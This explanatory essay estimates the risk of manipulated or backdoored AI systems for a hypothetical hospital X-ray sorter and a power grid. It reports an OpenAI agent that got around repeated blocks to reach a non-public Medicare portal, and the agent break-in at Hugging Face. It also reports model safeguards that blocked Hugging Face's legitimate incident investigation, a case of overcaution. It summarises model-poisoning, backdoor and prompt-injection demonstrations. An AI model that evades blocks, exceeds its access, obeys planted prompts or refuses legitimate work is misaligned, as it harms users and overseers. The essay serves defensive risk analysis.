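The most recent case involves an AI system, but nobody has shown any manipulation. On 18 June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers were using an internal model to look up public spending on medicines, and the agent found a way around repeated blocks.

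Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that the Medicare portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

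Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. The case is useful here because its dates are unusually well documented.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach. OpenAI waited another 30 days before it told anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister told the public on 24 September, 98 days after the breach.

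The time to detection depends on whether the agent had to be stopped or the server repaired. OpenAI could restrain its own agent from 11 August, but only Services Australia could repair the server, and it did not know about the breach for another month. During that month, anyone else could have exploited the same weakness. The Prime Minister said the investigation would examine why the agency had not detected the breach on its own.

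OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which is possible only if the records have been kept. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the discovery after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models live during tests. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that this had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that continuous monitoring can cut a delay of months to days.

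The breach apparently did close to zero harm per day, since the Prime Minister said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual. Almost all the known cost came from recovery. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that the government switched off the old portal and began moving its public data to newer platforms. The government also had to set up a task force and a forensic investigation.

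*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded it bungled its response. No law obliged it to act faster. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (Jose) reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that breach notifications were at their discretion. In November the Australian government announced that it would make them compulsory.

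A hospital can write a deadline for disclosing manipulation into its supplier contract without waiting for a law. If the supplier in the X-ray example discovers the manipulation and stays silent for 30 days, the delay harms one or two more people in one network, or about 66 across 40 networks of the same size that use the model.

### Choosing a figure for the time to detection

The dates of the three cases are:

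| Case | Occurrence | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | From model year 2009 | Researchers raised questions in 2014; the company admitted it in September 2015 | 18 September 2015 |
| Stuxnet, oldest known version | In circulation by November 2007 | Symantec identified it after July 2010 | February 2013 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI on 11 August 2026; Services Australia on 11 September | 24 September 2026 |

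An average of these delays would mean little. The table can't include manipulations that nobody has found, so it makes detection look faster than it is. Known cases can also make detection look slower than it is, because Stuxnet and the Volkswagen software became famous partly for being so well hidden, and a manipulation caught within a week rarely makes the news. None of the three cases involved a deliberately manipulated AI model.

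They are still useful for trying out different values of T. If the quiet X-ray manipulation lasted 54 days, the time OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach, it would harm three people before recovery. If it lasted five years, about how long it was before researchers raised questions about Volkswagen's cars, it would harm 100.

The network's own audit gives a better estimate than either case. With a 5% audit, the network could plan for 11 months and 18 people if it expects a four-point manipulation. If it expects a manipulator who knows how the audit works, it could plan for about 40 people over a five-year service life. Without an audit, it has no good reason to assume the manipulation would end before the sorter is retired.

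## Judging how likely manipulation is at present

The planning figures of 18 and 40 people apply only if someone manipulates the sorter. To estimate the chance of that in a given year, the network has to consider three questions separately: whether someone could do it, whether anyone has done it, and whether anyone has a reason to do it to this network.

Laboratory studies have shown that manipulation is possible for several kinds of model, including the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents. But many harmful things are possible and still rare. Anyone could loosen the wheel nuts on a parked ambulance, for example, but this is rare enough that hospitals don't plan their transport around it.

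### What has been observed

By January 2026, experiments with TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed AI system. Reese and colleagues, who report this finding, write that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild", but they do not consider this a guarantee of safety. They expect adversaries to have more reason to build backdoors as AI spreads through critical infrastructure.

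A scan of a repository can also miss backdoors, since TrojAI's detectors often did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of model. And it can't cover models that companies don't publish, which probably include most of the systems that hospitals and banks buy.

Two companies made similar statements later in the year. In July, *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post by Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, said there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also said there was no reliable way to detect such poisoning, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. In November, Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not seen attackers use a new backdoor method that its own researchers had developed, though that statement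 covers only one method.

*Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French article on AI security, links to a much more alarming report that 26% of organisations fell victim to AI data poisoning in a single year, according to the company IO. Few organisations can test for poisoning, so if a quarter of them believe they have found it, they are probably counting any bad data that got into a system, whether or not someone put it there on purpose.

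Simpler attacks on AI systems do happen. Some model files use a format that can contain program instructions, which a computer runs as soon as someone loads the model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. Another security company, Rapid7, has published file names and other signs that defenders can use to recognise such files. Reese and colleagues point out that the malicious models they know of had no hidden triggers, but such files show that criminals already use the places where a supplier might look for a starting model.

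Gmail's spam filter is a closer match because the attackers targeted what the model had learned. The filter learns partly from users' reports, and Google has described how groups of spammers reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Reese and colleagues describe such attempts as gradually "poisoning" the filter's criteria for unwanted mail. These outsiders had an obvious commercial motive for trying to corrupt the training of a very widely used system, and success would have been easy to spot because the spam would have landed in people's inboxes.

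The best-known insider case occurred at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters report, based on a Chinese news source, that an intern had sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with training. It also said that its commercial products were unaffected and that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars).

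This is an accusation by one side in a lawsuit, and ByteDance had an interest in making the damage sound small to its customers. Even in the worst account, the intern disrupted training, which colleagues notice when their models fail to improve. Nobody has claimed that he planted a behaviour in a finished product. The case shows that a junior employee can have enough access to do serious harm, and that a grievance or rivalry may be a sufficient motive.

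People have also changed the instructions of finished products. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said someone had altered the system prompt without authorisation. Users noticed within hours because the answers were plainly out of place. Two months later, a hacker added an instruction to an official release of Amazon's programming assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and said no customer had lost anything. Unlike the laboratory backdoors, both changes reached products that people were using, and both were crude enough for someone to catch quickly.

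Hidden manipulation for advertising may already be routine. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies had put the prompts behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with an AI assistant. A user who clicked the button also unknowingly told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The effect varied between assistants and over time.

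These prompts fit the definition of hidden manipulation, because the companies acted deliberately and the user saw nothing. They also fit the pattern of the observed cases, in which attackers used the simplest method that served their purpose. A dormant backdoor in a critical service would depart from that pattern.

### Whether backdoors are worth the trouble

Apruzzese and colleagues argued for this pattern in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). In the laboratory, researchers often fool a model by computing gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change the model's answer. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group, which brought together people from universities and industry, could not identify any real attacker who did this.

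*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still defends the argument as it applies to intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Outsiders can't see inside these detectors, and operators don't let them submit trial inputs. Attackers also can't change network traffic freely, because it has to follow technical rules. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical and take almost no effort.

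The argument is about fooling a model that nobody has tampered with, so it doesn't show how attractive backdoors are. But the same economic reasoning applies to backdoors. An attacker can get into a hospital's computers by sending staff a fake login page, or damage the hospital by encrypting its files. Either is easier than poisoning a model and waiting for the hospital to buy it.

Since 2022, however, making a backdoor has become very cheap. In 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who works for Semgrep and teaches cyber-security at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned a model whose weights are public. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that this cost under 100 dollars and took about an hour.

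She started with a harmless test, fine-tuning the model to write variable names in the style "patient_name" even when its instructions demanded "patientName". That worked easily, so she moved on to a real backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. She also found that larger models were easier to poison.

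Other demonstrations needed similarly few resources. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, an engineer's account of an earlier experiment, describes a backdoor that took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. Among other things, it caused a model that screens emails for fraud to classify every email from the engineer's own web domain as safe. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's researchers created a backdoor without training, by rewriting fewer than ten of a model's neurons, small units that had rarely been active. A change of date could then make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program.

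The people who ran the three demonstrations could alter the model themselves. A real attacker also has to get the altered model into use, as *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out. Fine-tuning an open model produces a new file with a new fingerprint, and anyone who stays with the original release is unaffected. The attacker has to persuade people to switch to the new file, break into the place where they get their copy, or work there.

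Cheaper backdoors increase the threat from insiders much more than the threat from outsiders. Suppose making a tampered model used to cost 10,000 dollars and now costs 100. An outsider must also spend 200,000 dollars on time, false identities and failed attempts to get a medical supplier to adopt it, so the total cost falls by less than 5%, from 210,000 to 200,100 dollars. An engineer who already works on the supplier's releases can get it adopted for almost nothing, so the total falls by nearly 99%.

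Alternatives to backdoors have become easier too. beSpacific's *How to poison AI research agents* describes an experiment by Hal Triedman and two colleagues at Cornell Tech on AI agents that research topics on the web. These agents often rely on the same few Reddit and Wikipedia pages, however the user words the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages made the agents recommend products that don't exist, including an invented cryptocurrency, so a fraudster who wants that result has little need for a backdoor.

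The sceptics are therefore probably right about most criminals and most services. Their argument is weakest where an attacker needs a system that keeps working normally for everyone else and misbehaves on command months later, which only a backdoor provides.

### Who would gain

The hospital network should ask who would want to manipulate its AI secretly. Extortionists mostly wouldn't, because they get paid only if the victim notices the damage, but spies and fraudsters need secrecy. A bank's fraud detector is an obvious target, since a criminal earns money on every fraudulent payment the detector misses.

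Medical research can be a target too. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that David Kaplan of the security company Origin built a model that secretly emails data to an outsider when someone uses it for drug discovery. A rival drug company could want such a model. Kaplan's was only a demonstration, but Origin points to a real precedent in ordinary software. In 2012 somebody replaced a secret number in firewalls made by the American company Juniper and could then read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. The change went unnoticed for about three years, until Juniper disclosed it in December 2015.

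It is harder to see who would profit from delaying 200 urgent X-rays a year. A hostile state might want to disrupt hospitals in a crisis, but it would then want a sudden failure on a chosen day. An individual might want one particular patient to die, or might hold a grudge against the supplier. The supplier has a less obvious motive. If the sorter performs badly on films from older machines without any manipulation, the supplier might secretly adjust the scores to keep the problem out of the customer's reports. It would not be trying to harm patients, just as Volkswagen's engineers wanted to sell cars and had no wish to poison anyone.

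A power grid has fewer commercial enemies than a bank but is a more attractive target for a foreign military. The Stuxnet attack showed that industrial plants can be such targets. Two services that run the same model can therefore face very different yearly chances of manipulation, so a single figure for all AI systems would be useless to both.

### What silence proves

The more likely attacks are to become public, the more strongly an absence of reports suggests that few have happened. If n attacks have taken place and each has an independent chance d of becoming public, the chance of seeing no reports is (1 − d)^n. When this is below 5%, the real number of attacks is probably lower than n.

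At this 95% level, no reports is compatible with up to 58 attacks if d is 5%, but with at most four if d is 50%. Dividing these limits by the number of services at risk gives an upper limit on the average yearly chance of attack for each service. The last column uses an invented figure of 10,000 comparable services observed for one year.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Most attacks compatible with silence | Highest average yearly chance per service |
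|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | 3% |
| 5% | 58 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 13 | 0.13% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.04% |

Nobody knows d, so the right row is unknown. A victim has to discover the manipulation, recognise it as deliberate and tell the public, and any of these steps may fail. A hospital that finds a bad sorter may replace it and never learn why it was bad.

Recent attacks have also had less time to become public. If every attack eventually becomes public, after five years on average and with the same chance of exposure each month, only about 9% of the attacks that began during the past year would be public by now. Having no public cases would be compatible with up to 30 such attacks. Of the attacks that began between five and six years ago, about 67% would be public, so having no public cases would be compatible with only two. The evidence is therefore strongest for a time when far fewer hospitals used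 AI and poisoning a model took more skill.

The calculation also treats the attacks as independent. If all the attackers use the same method and no current test can detect it, all the attacks stay hidden. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that the method remains unknown, and any number of attacks could then exist without one being discovered.

A network's own clean record is even weaker evidence. If the hospital network has used sorters for five years and found no manipulation, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 45% at the same 95% confidence level. This figure assumes the network would have noticed every manipulation.

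Even if a skilled attacker would leave no trace, finding no trace should not raise an analyst's estimate of the chance that attacks are happening, because finding none is at least as likely if there is no attacker. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance to ten attacks in the past year and an 80% chance to none. If each attack has a 5% chance of becoming public, a year with no public attacks should lower the 20% to about 13%. If each has a 50% chance, it should lower the 20% to about 0.02%. If attacks are perfectly hidden, the estimate should stay at 20%.

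### Behaviour that nobody planted

Undesirable behaviour that arises in training has already led to known incidents, with OpenAI's agents breaking into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. Two incidents at one company in two months provide little evidence about the risk from an X-ray sorter, which can't send commands to other computers. But a service that gives AI agents access to its systems has better evidence for this danger than for planted backdoors.

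Hugging Face's investigation ran into another unplanned problem. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company tried to use advanced closed models such as Claude Opus to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted break-in and blocked it, so the company switched to open-weight models. The safeguards were not secret or aimed at Hugging Face, but they still obstructed a legitimate user during an emergency. An operator that plans to use AI to investigate incidents should test beforehand whether safeguards will block the work.

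Developers publish their own judgements of how far their models can be trusted, often in a system card, which describes a new model's tests and known risks. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk from misalignment as "low". A buyer can't use that rating as an estimate of the yearly chance that something goes wrong, because Anthropic gave no number with it and was answering a different question.

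Developers make such ratings mainly with very large harms in mind. In a 2025 report on sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assessed whether the model's own actions might contribute to a catastrophe and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. A model that slightly underestimates how urgently certain patients need care could easily pass that assessment. The rating also can't cover changes that a customer, a contractor or a hacker makes after release, and a developer that secretly altered its own model would be very unlikely to mention it in the system card.

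METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the 2025 report and agreed with its overall conclusion, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. Its agreement is some evidence for the conclusion, because METR had no product to sell. But outside reviewers depend on the developer for access and much of the evidence, and METR's agreement about Claude Opus 4 doesn't extend to later models. A hospital should look for an outside review of the exact model it uses. If there is none, the rating is the supplier's opinion of its own product, though the supplier has much better access than anyone else.

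The network should estimate planted and unplanted behaviour separately. Manipulation requires someone to act, so it makes sense to estimate its chance per year. A false shortcut is either present in the model or absent, and the network can look for it by breaking down its audit results.

### Stating a yearly range

With so little data, a single figure such as "0.3% a year" would suggest knowledge that nobody has. A range is more honest, and the network can build it from the routes in its access table. For each route, someone writes down a low and a high estimate of the chance that anyone tries in a given year, and the same for the chance that the attempt works. Multiplying the two gives the yearly chance for that route. For the invented network, the result might look like this:

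| Route | Chance that someone tries | Chance that it works in this sorter | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, through public data or a downloaded model | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 | 0.0001% to 0.1% |
| Any of 50 insiders at the supplier or the network | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 to 1 in 2 | 0.01% to 0.5% |
| The supplier as a company | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 | Certain | 0.01% to 0.2% |
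| All routes together | | | 0.02% to 0.8% |

All these inputs are guesses, and the highest total is 40 times the lowest. Adding all the low estimates together, and all the high ones together, makes the range somewhat too wide, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The table is still more useful than the word "low" alone, since someone who disagrees can point to the entry they think is wrong.

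The network can compare the result with the calculation about silence. If there are 10,000 comparable services and an attack has a 5% chance of becoming public, the average service's yearly chance is at most about 0.6%. The high estimate of 0.8% is above that limit, so the network should lower it to 0.6% unless it has reason to consider itself a more likely target than average, or thinks that fewer than one in 20 attacks become public.

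The table also shows which precautions would matter most. If the supplier and the network halve the number of people who can change the sorter, the high estimate for insiders drops from 0.5% to 0.25%, and the total from 0.8% to 0.55%. If the supplier checks its downloads and data so carefully that outsiders succeed a tenth as often, the total drops only to 0.71%. Other guesses could change the order, so the network should try several before spending money.

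Specific information about a person or a supplier can outweigh everything in the table. Suppose the supplier dismisses an engineer who has threatened revenge, and forgets to cancel his access. If the network estimates a one in 20 chance that he tries and a one in two chance that he succeeds if he does, he alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, three times the previous high estimate. The right response is to cancel his access that afternoon, after which the estimate can go back down. A public quarrel between a supplier and its customer, such as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, is also worth examining, but it is much weaker evidence than a threat.

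A confirmed attack on a similar service would also change the network's range. If there are 10,000 services and a 5% chance that an attack becomes public, one public case suggests about 20 attacks, or a yearly chance of 0.2% per service. That is within the range, so the high estimate could stay the same, but the low estimate of 0.02% would be hard to defend. If the attacker was an insider at a supplier, though, the network would have no reason to raise its figure for poisoned web pages.

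Better reporting would make the absence of cases more informative. If laws such as the one Australia has announced raised the chance of an attack becoming public from 5% to 50%, another year without a report would lower the limit for the average service from 0.6% to 0.04%.

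## Weighing the danger against present risks and benefits

Whether the hospital network should use the sorter depends on how much good the sorter does and how much harm a manipulation would do, as well as on the 0.02% to 0.8% yearly chance of manipulation. A grid operator facing the same chance might have to decide differently.

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the yearly chance of manipulation at which a system's expected harm equals its expected benefit:

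break-even probability = yearly benefit / harm per manipulation

If the true chance is below this figure, the system does more good than harm on average. The operator therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above or below it.

Suppose the sorter spares 15 patients a year from harm because radiologists see their films sooner. With a 5% audit, a four-point manipulation harms 18 people before the network discovers it. The network would do better without the sorter only if the probability of manipulation were above 15 / 18, or 83% a year. The high estimate of that probability is 0.8%, about 100 times lower, and at that rate manipulation would harm an average of 0.14 people a year.

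The conclusion holds under much worse assumptions. If the manipulator knows how the audit works and harms 40 people, the break-even probability is 37.5%. If there is no audit and the manipulation harms 100 people over five years, that probability is still 15%.

A bigger danger is overstating the benefit. The figure of 15 patients has to be net of those harmed by the sorter's ordinary errors. The network also has to compare the sorter with the best alternative, not just with reading films in order of arrival. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before turning to AI. If a tick box for urgent cases on the X-ray request form would spare 12 of the same 15 patients, the sorter adds only three, and the break-even probability drops to 17%.

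The total can also hide who bears the harm. A hospital with a tenth of the network's urgent films gets about a tenth of the benefit, or 1.5 patients a year. If all 18 victims are that hospital's patients, its own break-even probability is only about 8%.

A hypothetical grid operator uses an AI system to decide how much electricity each power station supplies. The system saves 5 million euros a year in fuel, but a manipulator could use it to cause a blackout that costs 2 billion. The break-even probability is 5 / 2,000, or 0.25% a year. The hospital network's range includes values above and below that figure, and a grid is probably a more attractive target than a hospital. The operator therefore can't tell whether the system does more good than harm.

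It could limit the system's authority instead of arguing about the probability. The system could then change each station's output only within a narrow band, and independent relays (devices that disconnect equipment when readings become dangerous) would stop a failure from spreading. Suppose these measures limit the loss from any manipulation to 100 million euros and cost 1 million a year. The break-even probability rises to (5 − 1) / 100, or 4%, five times the top of the hospital network's range.

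The formula should use the average harm, but 2 billion is the worst case. If only one manipulation in ten caused the full blackout and the others did almost no damage, the average harm would be 200 million and the break-even probability 2.5%. An operator could also wrongly arrive at 2.5% by counting only the 200 million it would itself have to pay and ignoring the cost to its customers.

### Starting with known dangers

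The network's budget also has to cover other dangers. Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker using the gradient methods studied in laboratories, which is a reason to deal with documented failures and ordinary cyberattacks first. Both are common in hospitals. In June 2024, criminals encrypted the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one of them later reported that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

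Suppose the hospital network has a 5% yearly chance of such an attack, which would harm 30 patients. Better backups and login security that halved the harm would spare an average of 0.75 patients a year. Even at the high estimate, a perfect defence of the sorter against manipulation would spare 0.14 patients a year, less than a fifth as many.

This comparison is convincing if the documented cases are representative of all cases, but records undercount hidden attacks. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* mentions Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that had been inside critical US infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Volt Typhoon used conventional methods rather than tampered AI, so it is a reason to spend on ordinary security. But a 2022 ranking of dangers by documented cases would have omitted it.

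The two kinds of spending also overlap, because stricter control over who can log in and change files protects both the patient records and the sorter's settings and updates. The hospital has to choose between them only for specialised measures, such as a tampering test, and in those cases putting known dangers first is sensible given today's estimates.

### Preparing to absorb damage

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, rather than on restricting who can obtain powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions fail badly once someone gets round them and can leave many services dependent on the same few models. Downstream defences, such as secure computers and checks on consequential decisions,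 work regardless of what caused the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concerns government policy and leaves out military AI, but a hospital can apply much of the reasoning. They use the term "no regret" for policies that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents. Similarly, a network that can run for a month without its sorter will cope better with a manipulation, a ransomware attack or the supplier's bankruptcy.

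They also object to calculations like the ones above. They say a sound probability needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The consequences of each policy are uncertain too, and sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm.

The objection has less force for the X-ray sorter. The network can measure the benefit, and the break-even probability is so high that a 50-fold error in the estimated chance wouldn't change the decision. For the grid system with full authority, the objection is right. The estimated range includes the break-even point, so calculation alone can't settle the decision. The operator has to change the system, as it did when it limited the system's authority.

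Resilience is weaker against hidden dangers because recovery can't begin until somebody notices the problem, so a network's excellent fallback plans may go unused for 18 months. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give an AI system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. This is reasonable for the systems they are discussing, which take commands too literally, but a system with a backdoor would pass all of those earlier trials.

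The case for resilience doesn't depend on seeing AI as an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, rejects that premise but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) also treats resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national AI strategy.

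Agreement among experts hasn't led to much action. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this is because resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while the executive can impose a restriction alone. Hospitals have a similar problem, since one manager can ban a product but every ward has to practise working without it.

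### When the worst case should decide

The journalist Derek Thompson is more willing to restrict AI. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They answer that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, especially where a less restrictive measure would work. They also complain that he doesn't say exactly which restrictions he wants.

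In 2014, the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argued more generally for precaution, but only against harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. A small risk of such harm looks acceptable each time, but anyone who keeps taking it will eventually suffer the harm. A blackout with a 0.25% chance each year has about a 12% chance of happening at least once in 50 years. If the first blackout is ruinous, the savings expected in later years can't make up for it.

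The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong forms of precaution, which is that refusing to act also has dangers. If the hospital network rejects the sorter to protect patients from manipulation, it exposes 15 other patients a year to delay. The resulting injuries are just as irreversible, though nobody will trace them to the decision. Anyone arguing for precaution therefore needs a reason to treat one of the two harms as worse, such as its size or the impossibility of recovering from it.

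A grid operator following a strict worst-case rule chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, regardless of how likely that result is. An operator following an expected-value rule chooses the option with the best average result, which may be a different one. The table shows the yearly results in millions of euros, compared with using no AI.

| Option | Average if the yearly chance is 0.02% | Average if it is 0.25% | Average if it is 0.8% | Result in a year with a manipulation |
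|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority | +4.6 | 0 | −11 | −1,995 |
| Limited authority | +4.0 | +3.8 | +3.2 | −96 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By expected value, full authority is the best choice if the yearly chance of manipulation is below about one in 1,900 (0.05%), and limited authority is best if the chance is between that and 4%. Under the worst-case rule, having no AI is always best, even if the chance is one in a billion. The operator would then give up 4 million in savings every year to avoid a possible loss of 96 million. If the chance is one in 1,000, it would give up about 4 billion in savings for each loss it avoids.

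Expected value errs in the opposite direction, by accepting too much risk. If the operator has 500 million euros in reserve, a loss of 2 billion would bankrupt it, and a good average over thousands of years would not help. A sensible compromise is to rule out every option whose worst result the operator could not survive, then choose the one with the best average from the rest. This rule favors limited authority for any chance below 4%. If the true chance is only 0.02%, the operator pays about 600,000 euros a year for this caution, as it would for insurance.

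With a 5% audit, the two rules can agree on the X-ray sorter. Over five years the sorter spares 75 patients, and a manipulator who knows about the audit would harm about 40, so even a manipulated sorter would do more good than harm. Without the audit, a four-point manipulation would harm 100, and the worst-case rule would reject the sorter. Better estimates of the probability of manipulation could not resolve the resulting disagreement between the rules.

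### Defences that take years to build

Reese and colleagues argue for investing in defences before attacks become common, and the history of TrojAI supports their argument. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was a leading language model. The programme could not begin work on large language models until 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first that researchers could download. When the final report appeared in January 2026, nobody could yet remove a backdoor with certainty. A government that waits for the first confirmed attack before funding this research may wait years for a defence.

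The same history also gives a reason to hesitate, because money spent early can go into defences against the wrong technology. The early teams worked on image classifiers, and Reese and colleagues now describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for the largest language models. The programme's own managers and researchers wrote the report, and they have an interest in further funding, although they are frank about what failed.

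An operator can start by keeping the original model files and logs, which stay useful whatever detection methods come later. A contract clause that lets the hospital test the weights is easiest to get before the hospital signs. A specialised scanner can wait until someone has shown that it works on similar models.

### What each safeguard changes

Some safeguards lower the chance of manipulation, while others cap the loss or shorten the time it takes to detect the manipulation or recover from it. An operator that buys three safeguards of the same kind may still have no protection if that kind fails.

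| Safeguard | Main effect | Benefit without manipulation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | Cap the loss | Stop ordinary wrong commands | Reduce the system's usefulness |
| Independent physical protection | Caps the loss | Stops accidents of any origin | Fails if the same software controls it |
| Verified data and model files | Lower the chance | Catch damaged files and some bad labels | Don't reveal what a publisher put in before release |
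| Staged updates | Lower the chance that a bad version reaches everyone | Catch faulty updates early | A dormant backdoor shows no fault |
| Random audits | Shorten the time to detection | Find ordinary errors and drift | Take staff time |
| Practised manual fallback | Shortens recovery | Helps in every outage | Staff lose skill without practice |
| Tampering tests | Lower the chance | Can reveal natural triggers | Cover only some kinds of backdoor |

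Limits on authority have an advantage that a formula doesn't show, because an engineer can check the cap they put on the loss, but nobody can check a supplier's claim to have halved the chance of manipulation. The engineer can, for example, send the relays a dangerous reading and see whether they disconnect the equipment. The cap also still holds if the true chance of manipulation turns out to be ten times the estimate.

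In a staged update, one hospital gets the new version first while the others keep the old one. Staff can run both versions on the same films and look into any large difference. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to a small group of computers first, it could have prevented most of the crashes. Staged updates are most useful where many services share a model.

An audit can be much more beneficial against ordinary faults than against manipulation. Suppose new X-ray machines or another ordinary cause has a one in ten chance each year of raising the sorter's miss rate by four percentage points. If the fault would last five years without an audit and 11 months with one, the audit spares 82 patients per fault, or about eight a year on average. Against a manipulation of the same size, it spares between 0.02 and 0.7 patients a year. The network should therefore pay for the audit even if it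 thinks nobody will ever attack.

The case for a tampering test is weaker on these grounds, because although the test can find a false shortcut, an audit broken down by type of machine might find the same one more cheaply. The test makes the most sense where the possible loss is large, limits on authority can't reduce it, and the supplier allows access to the weights.

### What the agencies recommend for industrial plants

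The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC relies mainly on limits and fallbacks. Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They should also decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before the plant switches back, so that staff don't have to argue about it during an emergency.

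The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no lasting access to the plant. A maintenance model can then analyse readings from a turbine without being able to send it a command. A manipulated model can still give bad advice, so the agencies suggest training staff to check it against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

Before an AI system enters service, operators should try it on test equipment, then on more realistic equipment outside the running plant. Once it is in service, they should log its inputs and outputs under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. They should also keep a record of the system in a known good state so they can restore it.

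The agencies recommend that contracts require the supplier to explain which AI features a product contains and where any models run, and to tell customers when it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. They also recommend that the operator be able to switch AI features off. They add that a foreign supplier may have to follow its own government's directions even when they conflict with the customer's interests. A supplier ordered to secretly manipulate the AI would not need to break into the operator's systems.

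All of this guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment. The agencies also leave each operator to set its own safety thresholds, so two operators could both follow the guidance and accept very different risks.

### What European law requires

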